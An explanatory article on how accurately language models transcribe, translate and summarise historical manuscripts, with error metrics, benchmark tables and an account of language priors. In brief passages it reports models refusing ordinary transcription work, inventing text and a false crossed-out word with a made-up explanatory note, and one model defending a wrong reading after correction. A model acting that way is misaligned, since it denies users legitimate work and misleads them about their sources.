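# How faithfully language models transcribe, translate and summarise historical archival documents

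## What counts as a faithful transcription, translation or summary?

Archives and libraries hold letters, court records, parish registers and newspapers that most people cannot easily read. Historians and archivists transcribe these documents into typed text, and often translate or summarise them, so that others can search and use them without the original. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, now do a growing share of this work. Many current models accept a photograph of a page and return its text, a translation or a summary.

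A transcription, translation or summary is *faithful* if the source document supports it. A language model's output usually reads well whether or not it is faithful. The requirements differ for each of the three tasks, as a single line of writing can show.

### One line of a letter

Take an imaginary letter from a North American trading post in 1768. The page image shows brown ink, small raised letters where the writer shortened a word, and a blot over one word near the end. A *diplomatic transcription*, which keeps the spelling, errors, abbreviations and punctuation of the original, would run:

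> Octʳ yᵉ 9ᵗʰ Jnᵒ Pattin broᵗ 3 Mooss Skins & says yᵉ [1 word illegible] is froze over

A faithful transcription changes almost nothing in the text. The American Philosophical Society's *Transcription Conventions and Guidelines* ask for exactly what is on the page, including misspellings and abbreviations. Some judgement is still needed, since a hastily written character can look like two different letters, and Vander Meulen (1999) describes the transcriber's goal as an informed decision about what the writer actually put down. Transcribers put their own words in square brackets to separate them from the writer's. For an eighteenth-century letter, the Millar Project's *How to transcribe an 18thC manuscript letter* recommends bracketed notes for illegible words and torn margins, and a question mark before a doubtful reading, as in "[?hurt]". Both this guide and the Northumberland Archives'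 *Handy Hints Guide for Transcribing Documents* recommend switching off the spelling checker.

Projects differ on how strictly to transcribe. The *y* in *yᵉ* is a late form of thorn, an old letter for the sound *th*. Northumberland Archives want *yᵉ* typed as "the", while many editors print the *y*. Either is acceptable if the project writes down its rule and follows it, as the University of Hull advises its students to do.

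A *normalized* text moves spelling, capitals and punctuation towards modern usage:

> October the 9th. John Pattin brought 3 moose skins and says the [1 word illegible] is froze over.

The abbreviations have been expanded and "Mooss" has become "moose", but "froze" stays because "frozen" would change the writer's grammar as well as his spelling. Editors have long separated the words of a text from surface features such as spelling and punctuation, and Driscoll's *Levels of transcription* starts from this distinction to describe the range from strictly diplomatic to fully modernized copies. "Pattin" also stays, because nothing in the line shows whether the man was a Patten or a Patton. "Jnᵒ" can become "John" because it is a standard short form of the name, but a bare "J." would have to remain "J.". Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Pre-Editorial Normalization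 for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*: the "G." of "G. dixit" ("G. said") in a medical text can safely be expanded to Galen, but the "S." of "S. Parisiensis" in a charter might be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else.

Editors need not mark every such change. *The Conventions of Textual Treatment*, a chapter of a manual for editors from the University of Virginia Press, distinguishes overt emendation, which the reader sees in brackets or an adjacent note, from silent emendation, which leaves no trace in the reading text. Many respectable editions make certain classes of small changes silently but list those classes in a statement of method. The online edition of Nelson's *La Ronge Journal, 1823* describes its changes and also prints the corrected text alongside a verbatim copy of every line. A model that returns only "moose" to someone who asked for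 an exact copy has neither disclosed the change nor supplied the verbatim text.

Clérice and colleagues want normalization to be a separate step after transcription. If software does both in one pass, nobody can tell whether a wrong word came from misreading the page or misinterpreting the language. They cite a model that expanded the Latin abbreviation *dia* to *diaconus*, "deacon", where the text meant *diabolus*, "devil". A reader could have found the mistake quickly by checking an intermediate transcription that kept *dia*.

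In translation nearly every word changes, so the test moves from letters to meaning. In French the line might become:

> Le 9 octobre, John Pattin a apporté 3 peaux d'orignal et dit que le/la [1 mot illisible] est gelé(e).

The translation uses "le/la" because French nouns have gender. A lake is *le lac* and a river is *la rivière*, and the blot hides which of them froze, if either did. A translator may change word order and lose the rustic flavour of "froze" without comment, but choosing *la rivière* without a note would fill a gap that the English transcription left open. That error could then reach a published edition, because translations and transcriptions both serve as its working copy, as the University of Virginia Press notes in *From Transcriptions to Editorial Texts*.

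A summary can leave out details without marking each omission, as in "On 9 October John Pattin delivered three moose skins and reported ice." But it should not add details. "Pattin sold three moose skins" adds a sale that the letter does not mention. "The river had frozen by 9 October" adds the river and drops "says", which presents one man's report as fact. An omission is unfaithful here if it changes what a reader would conclude from the letter.

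Suppose Pattin was lying about the ice to avoid another trip. "Is froze over" would still be the faithful copy, and a version corrected from weather records would be true about the ice but unfaithful to the document. The lie may be what a historian is looking for. Driscoll holds that no distinction in textual scholarship is more fundamental than that between "what is physically present in the source and what is not", and he wants editors to record what is on the page separately from what they think ought to be there.

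### The software that reads the page

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of printed text into characters. Early programs cut a page into single letters and classified each by hand-designed features. Developers have since moved to neural networks trained on images paired with correct text (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, 2026). Old print remains difficult for OCR. Eighteenth-century books use a long s (ſ) that looks very like an f, join letters into ligatures, and often have ink that has spread or bled through from the other side of the sheet.

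Handwritten text recognition (HTR) does the same job for handwriting, where letter shapes vary from one writer to the next. HTR software usually needs examples of similar hands. Transkribus, a recognition platform run by a cooperative of researchers, archives and libraries, has a reference page titled *Character Error Rate (CER)* that gives the requirement as 15 to 30 corrected pages for a collection in one consistent hand and 50 to 100 for registers kept by many clerks. Some researchers, including Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) in *METATR*, refer to OCR and HTR together as automatic text recognition.

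A *traditional recognizer* is software built only to read text from images, such as Tesseract, Kraken or the standard Transkribus models. It tends to work in stages: one component finds the blocks of text on the page, another finds the lines, and another turns each line into characters. Mistakes in an early stage carry into later ones. If the program mistakes two columns for one, it joins the top line of the left column to the top line of the right, and the result is useless even if every letter is correct. Errors in the last stage mostly come from confusing letters that look alike, and many produce a string that is not a word. For example, in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, by Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), the recognizer TrOCR read "ſummoned" as "ſummened".

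A *vision-language model* is a language model that takes images as well as text and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image and the text already written. Examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, as well as smaller models made for documents. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these smaller models, trained on a dataset of 99,491 pages from 155 historical collections. Such a model has a *language prior*, meaning that some words are more probable than others before the image is taken into account. The prior can help the model read a faded word, but it can also make the model misread a strange word that is perfectly legible. There is no sharp boundary between these models and traditional recognizers, because TrOCR also generates its text in sequence. Vesalainen and colleagues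 found that it wrote "incapable" where the book had "inequality".

### Counting errors

To score a transcription, researchers compare it with a *ground truth*, a transcription that people have checked. They count the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the ground truth. An edit is a substitution (one character for another), a deletion (a character missing from the output) or an insertion (a character that should not be there). The character error rate is then

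CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of characters in the ground truth

and the word error rate, WER, is the same calculation with whole words in place of characters.

If the page has "Mooss" and the software returns "Moose", there is one substitution in five characters:

CER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%

WER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 1 = 100%

The same one-character error produces lower error rates in a longer passage. "Jno Pattin brot 3 Mooss Skins" has 29 characters, counting spaces, and six words, so one wrong character gives a character error rate (CER) of 3.4% and a word error rate (WER) of 16.7%. Misreading the 3 as an 8 would produce the same scores, although it changes the number of skins.

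Both rates can exceed 100% if the output contains a lot of extra text. Boillet and colleagues recorded a CER of 1,693% for one small model on seventeenth-century parish marriage records. Some projects prevent this by changing the denominator. OCR-D, a German project on historical print, divides by the sum of the edits and the correct characters, so its rate cannot exceed 100%. Text preparation also affects the rates. Boillet and colleagues convert both texts to lower case before scoring, so "Mooss Skins" and "mooss skins" count as identical. Two published error rates are comparable only if the studies prepared the texts and calculated the rates in the same way.

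### Four failures and an ordinary misreading

Four kinds of unfaithful transcription need separate names, because they have different causes and call for different checks.

| Failure | What happens | On the sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Silent normalization | Spelling, capitals or punctuation move towards a more expected form, unmarked | "Mooss Skins" becomes "moose skins" |
| Invention | The output contains text that corresponds to nothing in the source | "River" appears in place of the blot |
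| Substitution | A different plausible word or name replaces the one on the page | "Pattin" becomes "Martin" |
| Omission | Text from the source is missing, with no notice | The line stops after "Skins" |

Many papers use the word *hallucination* for some or all of these. Gardella and colleagues found all four, which they name slightly differently, in work on a typewritten Uruguayan archive. Their working definition of a hallucination is linguistically plausible text that has no direct visual evidence in the image or contradicts it. Reading a damaged "e" as a "c" is an ordinary misreading, not a hallucination, because the damaged letter does look like a "c".

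Invention and substitution fit this definition easily. Omission falls outside it, because there is no generated text to check against the image. Silent normalization is a borderline case. If the final *s* of "Mooss" is clear, transcribing the word as "Moose" meets the definition, because "Moose" is plausible English but contradicts the page. Yet most editors would hesitate to class a modernized spelling with a made-up name.

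Normalization and misreading are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In a quick hand a final *s* can look like an *e*, so a single "Moose" could be the result of either. A reader has to check the image to see whether the stroke could pass for an *e*. Several cases are better evidence than one, because misread letters should sometimes turn a modern spelling into an odd one, whereas normalization only turns odd spellings into modern ones.

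### Why small details matter to historians

Before spelling was standardized, it varied with place, period and writer, and scholars use this variation as evidence. The *Linguistic Atlas of Late Medieval English* records 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through". *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites these figures to explain why people normalize spelling. A library that needs keyword search has good reason to merge the forms, but merging them removes evidence that a scholar needs to work out where a scribe learned to write.

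Names and dates hold much of a document's factual content, but the surrounding words do little to show what they should be. After "Jno" almost any surname makes sense, and "the 9th" reads as well as "the 6th". Gardella and colleagues think this is why names and dates are more prone to plausible errors. Northumberland Archives warn family historians that a surname could be spelled several ways even within one document. A well-meant correction can therefore attach a person to the wrong family, and changing even one letter may be enough. In a sample line on the Transkribus page, a man named Müller appears before a court in 1782 and the software reads "Muller". That is one wrong character in 72, a character error rate (CER) of 1.4%, which Transkribus classes as excellent. Models can also add names that aren't in the document. Clérice and colleagues report that Bottaioli, Tarride and colleagues,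 in *Normalized vs Diplomatic Annotation* (2025), found this risk in Uruguayan birth certificates, where models trained to transcribe and normalize at the same time could give middle names to people who had none.

A faithful transcription also records gaps. Editors distinguish words lost to damage from words the scribe forgot to write, and some use the number of dots inside a bracket to show roughly how much is missing. Driscoll would let an editor supply a lost word only with a very high degree of certainty, and otherwise mark the gap with its cause and length. A later reader who sees "[1 word illegible]" in the sample line can try a better photograph or look for a second copy of the letter, but would have no reason to do so if the transcription had "River" there instead.

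## How accurately do models read old documents now?

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, gets fewer than 2% of characters wrong when it transcribes English letters and papers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but with medieval Latin court rolls it often produces lines that are not in the original. Historians who call handwriting recognition "solved" and those who disagree have mostly been looking at different documents.

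### One set of English documents, 2024 to 2026

Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy, historians at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, have tested successive models on largely the same fifty pages since 2024. *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) describes the pages as containing 9,911 words in 33 different hands, written between 1761 and 1827 and mostly about the North American fur trade. Thirteen pages are scans of black-and-white microfilm, and eleven are photographs from a phone or similar device.

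The team wanted pages that the models had not seen in training, and as far as the team knows, nobody has ever put these online. When they tried well-known web collections from McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to transcribe nearly every page and gave "recitation" as the reason. Google built in this block to keep the model from reproducing its training data. Error rates on pages from those collections were also several standard deviations lower than on the offline set.

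In 2024 the best language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, was only slightly ahead of Transkribus's general model, Text Titan I. A year later Humphries and Leddy (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, ran Gemini 3 Pro over the fifty documents ten times, or about 100,000 words in all. These are the strict scores, in which any difference from the ground truth counts as an error:

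| Model | Year of test | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus PyLaia | 2024 | 10.3% | 27.0% |
| Transkribus Text Titan I | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% |
| OpenAI model (version not named) | 2025 | 16.81% | 23.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.28% | 9.03% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.67% | 4.42% |
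| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.30% | 5.59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 2.99% | 6.92% |

Humphries and Leddy attribute about 76% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors to capitals, punctuation, formatting, or text that is ambiguous or illegible. Without these errors, the rates fall to 0.69% of characters and 1.33% of words. On a 200-word page, about nine words would have some discrepancy under the strict score, which includes these errors, and fewer than three under the looser score, which excludes them. The looser score used in 2024 also allowed modernised spelling, such as "employed" for "employ'd", so only the strict scores can be used to measure progress between the two years. Humphries and Leddy removed underlining and superscripts before scoring, so even the strict scores don't count "Octr" for "Octʳ" as an error.

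In 61% of its errors, Gemini 3 Pro replaced what was on the page with something statistically more likely, usually by standardizing capitalization, punctuation or spelling. It sometimes corrected a writer's misspellings but never introduced its own. Another 6% of the errors were in names and numbers, which are hard to predict from context. If these percentages are of word errors, that is roughly one wrong name or number every two pages, which is a lot for anyone building a database of people and dates.

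Humphries and Leddy report no hallucinations, which they define as insertions or replacements that do not derive from the text. In 10,040 words, they found 20 errors of the type "these" for "those" and "where" for "were", which they classed as spelling errors. A historian might class them differently, because each replaces the writer's word with another plausible English word. One reader replied that Gemini, which he usually uses for handwriting, can skip whole lines and swap words.

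The settings made a large difference. The pair used Gemini through its programming interface, and they warn that the version in Google's app and website behaves very differently. They set the temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero, and the image resolution to high. Most current models can also reason at length before they answer, but scores were up to 75% better with reasoning set to its minimum. Humphries suspects that longer reasoning leads the model to change a correct first reading. He illustrated this with a trick picture of a clock. The model gave the right time in 95% of attempts with little reasoning but nearly always failed with a lot, although the right answer usually appeared early in its reasoning. The clock is an analogy, not a test on manuscripts, but minimal reasoning also improved transcription by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

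Newer models are not always more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the same pages than its predecessor, the Gemini 3 Pro preview, which has the best score in the table but has since been shut down by Google. Among specialized tools, *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026) announces a successor to Text Titan I that makes about 47% fewer character errors on average, by Transkribus's own account. A cut of that size would lower Text Titan I's error rate in the table from 8.0% to a little over 4%, close to Claude Opus 4.5, but an average over other material may not hold for these fifty pages.

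By autumn 2026 some historians had moved on from transcription to harder tasks. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, treats transcription as routine research assistance and describes using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to work on open historical problems in seventeenth-century letters. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, writes that OpenAI's model can research such problems from end to end. These successes don't show how often models make transcription errors, because a model could do all of this and still modernise spellings as it reads.

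### What human error rates are a fair comparison?

Humphries and Leddy compare Gemini with typists. In a 1980s study, experienced professionals made errors in 0.95% of characters on average and novices in 3.2%, and one of the best typists on record managed about 0.23%. A 2022 study of 1,301 university students found error rates of 12 to 21%. All of these people were copying typed text, so Humphries and Leddy expect people to make more errors on handwriting. Commercial transcription services guarantee a character error rate of 1% on legible text, according to *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*.

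Typing tests, however, measure typing accuracy more than reading. In the professional study, 68% of errors were mechanical slips such as hitting a neighbouring key, and most of those leave a string that any proofreader will spot. A better comparison would be between two trained people who read the same manuscript independently. In *ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026), two annotators transcribed the same 127 lines of medieval Arabic under a common set of rules. Their transcriptions differed in 2.6% of characters, with a range of 1.6% to 4.5% depending on the manuscript. The paper cites earlier work that found differences of 10.5% to 13.3% between crowd volunteers and archivists on eighteenth-century Venetian records.

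The fifty English pages have no comparable figure for how often two careful readers would differ. If they would also differ by about one percent, part of Gemini's 1.67% is disagreement with one particular editor, and further gains will be hard to measure against a single ground truth. The score supports the claim that Gemini 3 Pro makes about as few errors as a competent person on this material, but not that its errors are as easy to find.

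### The dispute over "solved"

In the same week, the historian Dan Cohen (2025) went further, announcing in *The Writing Is on the Wall for Handwriting Recognition* that one of the hardest problems in digital humanities "has finally been solved". His evidence was Gemini's transcriptions of three letters: one from the mathematician George Boole to his sister in 1850, one from the American politician Charles Carroll to Alexander Hamilton in 1799, and one from Jane Austen in 1808. Cohen judged the first transcription perfect and the second "another perfect job". Austen had turned her sheet and written across her own lines, and Gemini transcribed a few lines, then noted that the rest was too obscured, which Cohen praised as candour.

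Alix Chagué, a specialist in automatic transcription, replied within days in *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (Chagué, 2025). Chagué first argues that a sample of three English letters by people with published biographies cannot represent the documents that users bring to this software, and that Gemini did not finish the one difficult layout.

She also checked the output against the images. Boole seems to have split "occasionally" across two lines, and Gemini gave the full word followed by an extra "[try]", with a note about scribbled handwriting. In the Carroll letter, it showed the word "transmitted" as crossed out, though nothing is crossed out in the original. It added a note that Carroll had probably struck the word to avoid repeating himself and then forgotten to replace it. A reader without the image would get a false idea of how Carroll wrote the letter, along with a plausible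 reason to believe it. A character error rate would not count this mistake, because every letter of "transmitted" is correct.

These errors also affect how to interpret the Austen letter. Cohen sees a model that admits when it cannot read, while Chagué sees one that kept producing false notes as long as it could write fluent text and stopped only when the page became impossible to read. She makes clear that she is guessing when she suggests that some calibrated level of uncertainty triggers the stop. Even without that explanation, the Boole and Carroll notes show that a model's expression of doubt in one place is little evidence that the rest is accurate.

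Whether models saw the documents in training is harder to settle. Chagué notes that the Cork archive's website describes the Boole letter, mentioning his monotonous life and his wish that Maryann would visit for the climate. A model trained on that description would find the letter easier to read, but she does not show that Gemini was. Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) tested for such exposure in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*. They blanked out three words per page in samples from seven public handwriting datasets and asked models to fill them in from memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 27 of 300 right and GPT-4o got 17, which they take as a sign that the datasets were not in the training data. However, the test detects only word-for-word recall, and a model could also benefit from knowing a letter's subject. The offline pages used by Humphries and colleagues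 are a better safeguard, and Gemini 3 Pro's low error rate on them makes it unlikely that memory explains most of its skill with English handwriting.

Older handwriting software got about 80% of words right on one set of documents and 88% on another. Cohen had written that such software struggled to reach 80%, which Chagué called false for documents like his. When she scored Transkribus on the Boole letter, about 95% of characters and 88% of words were correct, and some of the errors were invisible to the eye, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin "B". On the fifty fur-trade pages, however, Text Titan I got almost exactly 80% of words right.

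Editors who have tried Gemini on their own collections mostly agree with Cohen about its quality and with Chagué about the need for checking. An editor of the letters of presidents Taylor and Fillmore reports in American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) that Gemini read nearly every word of some notoriously bad handwriting. In another letter, it turned "Vetos" into "Votes", which changed the meaning of a sentence about the president rejecting bills. It also misread places where one word was written over another, and its replies kept defending the wrong reading when the editor corrected it. The project will accept Gemini's transcriptions as first drafts but keep every round of human proofreading.

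Accuracy also varies by product. *Gamechanger* (Minturn, 2026) describes a January 2026 session in which library staff at the University of Virginia gave four chatbots 15 deliberately hard items. Nearly every group rated Gemini best, and all of them rated Microsoft's Copilot, which the university provided free to everyone, poorly. Copilot got every name wrong in the daybooks of the Richmond police guard.

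### Other languages and older hands

The widest comparison across languages is *CHURRO*, which tested general models from 2025 alongside its own small specialized one. It reports similarity instead of error: 100% minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, so higher is better. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80.9% on print and 63.6% on handwriting, against 82.3% and 70.1% for the specialized model. Averages hide most of the story. These are some of the scores for handwriting:

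| Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | CHURRO model |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Arabic | 87.0% | 77.5% |
| English | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Chinese | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| Latin | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| Turkish | 45.7% | 69.1% |
| Hebrew | 30.4% | 42.3% |
| Japanese | 18.0% | 59.6% |
| Sanskrit | 15.8% | 21.5% |

English does not have the highest score, which is surprising for models that learn mostly from English text. This is probably because each score depends on the sample of pages as much as on the language. The test set has at most 30 handwritten pages per language, and one language's pages may be neat while another's are damaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 74.6% on Chinese handwriting but 6.6% on Chinese print, because the printed pages include many two-page newspaper spreads with vertical text and irregular article shapes. The low scores for Sanskrit and Hebrew are probably not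 just chance, since even taking the best answer from any system for each page gives only 26.1% and 59.1%.

Training on historical pages reduced invented text, an improvement that an average score does not show. Before training, the small model behind CHURRO produced major inventions on 36% of 50 sampled pages. When it could not read an eighteenth-century Dutch letter, it wrote the Dutch for "This is a letter." After training, it produced no inventions on the sample, but 16% of the pages still had serious reading-order errors.

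Crosilla and colleagues compared general models with Transkribus, using versions available in October 2024. All of these have since been replaced, but the pattern is informative. The table gives the CER of the best language model on each collection next to that of the Transkribus model:

| Collection | Best language model | Transkribus |
|---|---|---|
| English, modern | 1.71% | 9.13% |
| French, modern | 1.63% | 10.71% |
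| English, 18th–19th century | 8.01% | 7.07% |
| Italian, 18th century | 20.55% | 25.94% |
| Italian, 19th century | 26.43% | 37.23% |
| German, French and Italian, 19th century | 41.19% | 14.40% |
| German, 15th–19th century | 71.17% | 40.63% |

Crosilla and colleagues conclude that language models do better on English and on modern handwriting. The evidence seems stronger for modern handwriting than for English, because the models read modern French as well as modern English but did much worse on historical pages. Transkribus narrowly led on the older English set, the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, perhaps partly because earlier Transkribus models were trained on those papers.

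Medieval court records add another difficulty because the scribes left letters out of about half the words. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) transcribed 193 cases from English royal courts, written in abbreviated Latin that only a few dozen scholars read with ease. On 20 test cases, Gemini 3 Pro, working alone, invented lines in nine and returned nothing in two. It got fewer than 30% of the words wrong in only three. The team had classed five of the nine cases with invented lines as standard, so how easy a case was for an expert did not predict whether the model would fail. The model's accuracy also changed between attempts at the same case, whereas Humphries and Leddy saw near-identical runs on English text.

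The prompt may have made this worse. The team instructed Gemini to expand abbreviations without marking them and to guess when unsure, which discourages it from writing "[illegible]" where an editor would want it. Even so, the team's own model, with 19 million parameters and about 3,600 lines of training text, produced usable transcriptions of all 20 cases, with a WER of 17.8%. When Gemini revised that model's output without seeing the image, the rate fell to 11.9%. The other general models the team tried (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1) refused the task or made up a text.

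Results for medieval Arabic are more even but still poor. The manuscripts used by El Jamiy and colleagues include 13 copies of a chapter on the distances of the planets by the eleventh-century astronomer al-Bīrūnī, made by different scribes over about 800 years. Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper version of the Pro model, misread 16 to 22% of characters and more than half of the words. The two human annotators differed on 2.6% of characters. CHURRO scored 77.5% for handwritten Arabic in its own test, but its error rates here were 59 to 120%, so a good score for a language evidently does not carry over to a different kind of manuscript in that language.

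Arabic scribes sometimes stretch a word with a long horizontal stroke. In this test, one stretched word sent Gemini into a loop, and it generated 4,037 characters for a line of 11. That line alone raised the error rate for a whole experiment from 18.9% to 74.3%. The team removed stretching marks from the texts before calculating its published scores. This is reasonable for measuring typical reading, but it can hide failures that an archive processing a million lines would still have to find.

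### Pages with difficult layouts

A page can be perfectly legible and still defeat a model. For HKUST Library's *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* (2026), staff at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology chose five clear clippings from Chinese newspapers of 1945. The columns run vertically from right to left and wrap around pictures and headlines. Each of the three models failed in its own way:

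- Doubao, a Chinese model, recognized the characters well but often read the columns in reverse order. It also changed traditional characters to simplified ones and at times repeated one character dozens of times.
- GPT-5 read the headline of an article about re-educating Japanese prisoners, lost its place in the text, and supplied a ten-point list of policies that the newspaper never printed.
- Gemini 3 followed the columns correctly but turned a phrase about performing plays on "Japanese bandit atrocities" into one about "daily meaningful plays".

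The study gives no error rates, and Gemini did at least some of the scoring, so it can't be used to rank the three. Its examples are still useful because the images were clear, so bad scans didn't cause the errors. HKUST Library blames Gemini's error on safety training that steers the model away from offensive language. It also notes that the characters for "bandit" and "daily" are easy to confuse by eye. Simply misreading the character and then guessing the rest of the phrase would produce the same error.

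## Why do models write text that is not on the page?

A vision-language model writes whichever word is most probable given the page and the text it has already written. It can therefore replace a rare word with a common one, even when the rare word is clearly legible. It can also write a word that fits the surrounding text where the page has no legible writing.

### How a model chooses each token

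A vision encoder, a neural network for images, first turns the page into a series of numerical vectors. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (Ayllon, Gandia and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) describes two ways to pass these vectors to the language model. One puts them in the same sequence as the words of the prompt, as if they were extra words. The other keeps them separate and lets the language model use them at each step.

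After that, transcription works like any other text generation. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and usually writes the most likely one. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that marks the end. No step ties a token to a particular place on the page, so the model has to learn in training which part of the page to transcribe next and when to stop.

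A traditional recognizer for single lines works differently. *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR* (Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan, 2018) describes one that scales each line to a height of 30 pixels and moves along it in strips two pixels wide. For each strip, it gives a probability for every character and for a "blank", meaning that no new character belongs there. The simplest way to get text from this is to take the most likely symbol for each strip, merge repeats and drop the blanks. Every character in the output then comes from a particular part of the line, and there can't be more characters than strips.

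*PP-OCRv6* (2026) presents a recognizer with this kind of link to the image. The paper says this link is why the recognizer copies deliberate misspellings that GPT-5.5 and three other vision-language models corrected. The developers chose the examples, so these show that the difference exists but not how common it is.

Traditional recognizers also have a language prior, but a small one. Sabir and colleagues trained one on sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*, then tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights*, both as written and with the letters shuffled. Shuffling the letters raised the character error rate from 0.5% to 2.9% in one font, and by 0.2 and 1.4 points in two others. The recognizer had learned some English spelling even though it was trained only to recognize letters. It used about five characters of context, whereas a vision-language model can use the whole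 page and everything it learned in training. Developers can also add a separate language model to a traditional recognizer, as *A Study on Effects of Implicit and Explicit Language Model Information* (2020) did with statistics on which characters and words tend to follow one another.

### Weighing the ink against the prior

Bayes's rule describes how an ideal reader would combine the two sources of information:

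P(reading | image, context) ∝ P(image | reading) × P(reading | context)

The first term on the right is how well the ink fits a reading, and the second is the language prior. A vision-language model doesn't calculate the two terms separately and may not weigh them correctly, but the formula helps distinguish the kinds of error it can make.

Suppose the last character of "Mooss" in the sample letter's "3 Mooss Skins" looks much more like an *s* than an *e*, so the ink fits "Mooss" 20 times better than "Moose". But in the model's training text, "Moose" is 1,000 times more common than "Mooss" in such a phrase. This example uses invented numbers and treats each word as a single token.

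| Illustrative weights | "Mooss" | "Moose" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the ink | 20 | 1 |
| Language prior | 1 | 1,000 |
| Product | 20 | 1,000 |

The odds in favour of "Moose" are 50 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A model set to pick the most likely token would write "Moose" on every run, so running it again would not expose the error. These numbers are made up, but *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all read a "Mooss" in the fifty English test documents as "Moose".

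Either term could change the result. In a sharper photograph, the ink might fit "Mooss" 5,000 times better than "Moose", which would make "Mooss" the likelier reading by 5 to 1. The prior might also suit the document better. Someone who had read hundreds of traders' letters might think "Moose" only 10 times likelier than "Mooss" before seeing the ink, and would then favour "Mooss" by 2 to 1 from the original photograph.

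The blot near the end of the letter is the extreme case. Every short word fits a blot about equally well, so the first term cancels out and the output depends only on the prior. If "River" is the likeliest word after "says yᵉ", the model writes "River". It writes "[1 word illegible]" only if the prompt or the training has made that note the likeliest text at that point. Gardella and colleagues suspect that high scores on clean, modern test documents partly reflect skill at predicting language, and that this skill becomes a liability on badly damaged pages.

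Names, dates and sums are hard to predict from the surrounding words, so the model's prior over possible readings is often almost flat. If the ink is also unclear, the model is close to guessing, but what it writes looks as certain as the rest of the text.

The prior seldom overrides the ink when the best models transcribe readable English. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* estimates that Gemini 3 Pro leaves old spelling and capitals uncorrected about 99% of the time. In most cases, then, the fit with the ink must outweigh the prior by a wide margin.

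### Tests with altered text

When a model gets a word wrong in a real manuscript, it is hard to tell whether the cause was poor ink or the model's strong expectation of what the text says. Researchers can separate the two by altering a text before printing it, so that the letters are clear but the words are improbable.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) changed about 5% of the characters on each of 1,455 pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. In one version they shuffled the inner letters of some words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". All 15 systems copied most of the altered English words correctly. When olmOCR, a vision-language model made for OCR, got a shuffled word wrong, it restored the original word 59% of the time. The traditional recognizers Tesseract and docTR never did this. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, which is also a vision-language model,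 so not all such models rewrite what they read.

The team then looked inside one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, while it read single highlighted words. The model put more weight on the part of the image containing the word when the letters were shuffled than when they were normal, so it had not skipped over the change. It rewrote a word only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. The model restored the normal spelling of shuffled words 8 to 10% of the time for words of four to six letters, 3% of the time for seven-letter words, and never for longer ones. It also never turned strings of random letters into the original word. This fits the formula, because a random string has no similar, common word for the prior to favour, whereas a period spelling that differs from the modern one by a single letter does.

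A weaker image should give the prior more influence, and Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, found this in DeepSeek-OCR. This model compresses a page into a small number of image tokens, and the user can choose how many. The table shows its precision on ordinary English and on made-up words of random letters:

| Setting | Ordinary English | Random letters |
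|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest image tokens) | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 61.7% |

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional recognizer, lost only 4.9 points on the random letters and still scored 89.5%. When Liang and colleagues swapped letters in real words, DeepSeek-OCR sometimes corrected them, reading "ayreadl" as "already". But its output for random letters was mostly garbled rather than corrected. For example, it read "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy". DeepSeek-OCR's drop in precision overstates how much it repairs text, because some of the drop comes from difficulty with any unfamiliar sequence of letters.

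### Greek and Arabic editions

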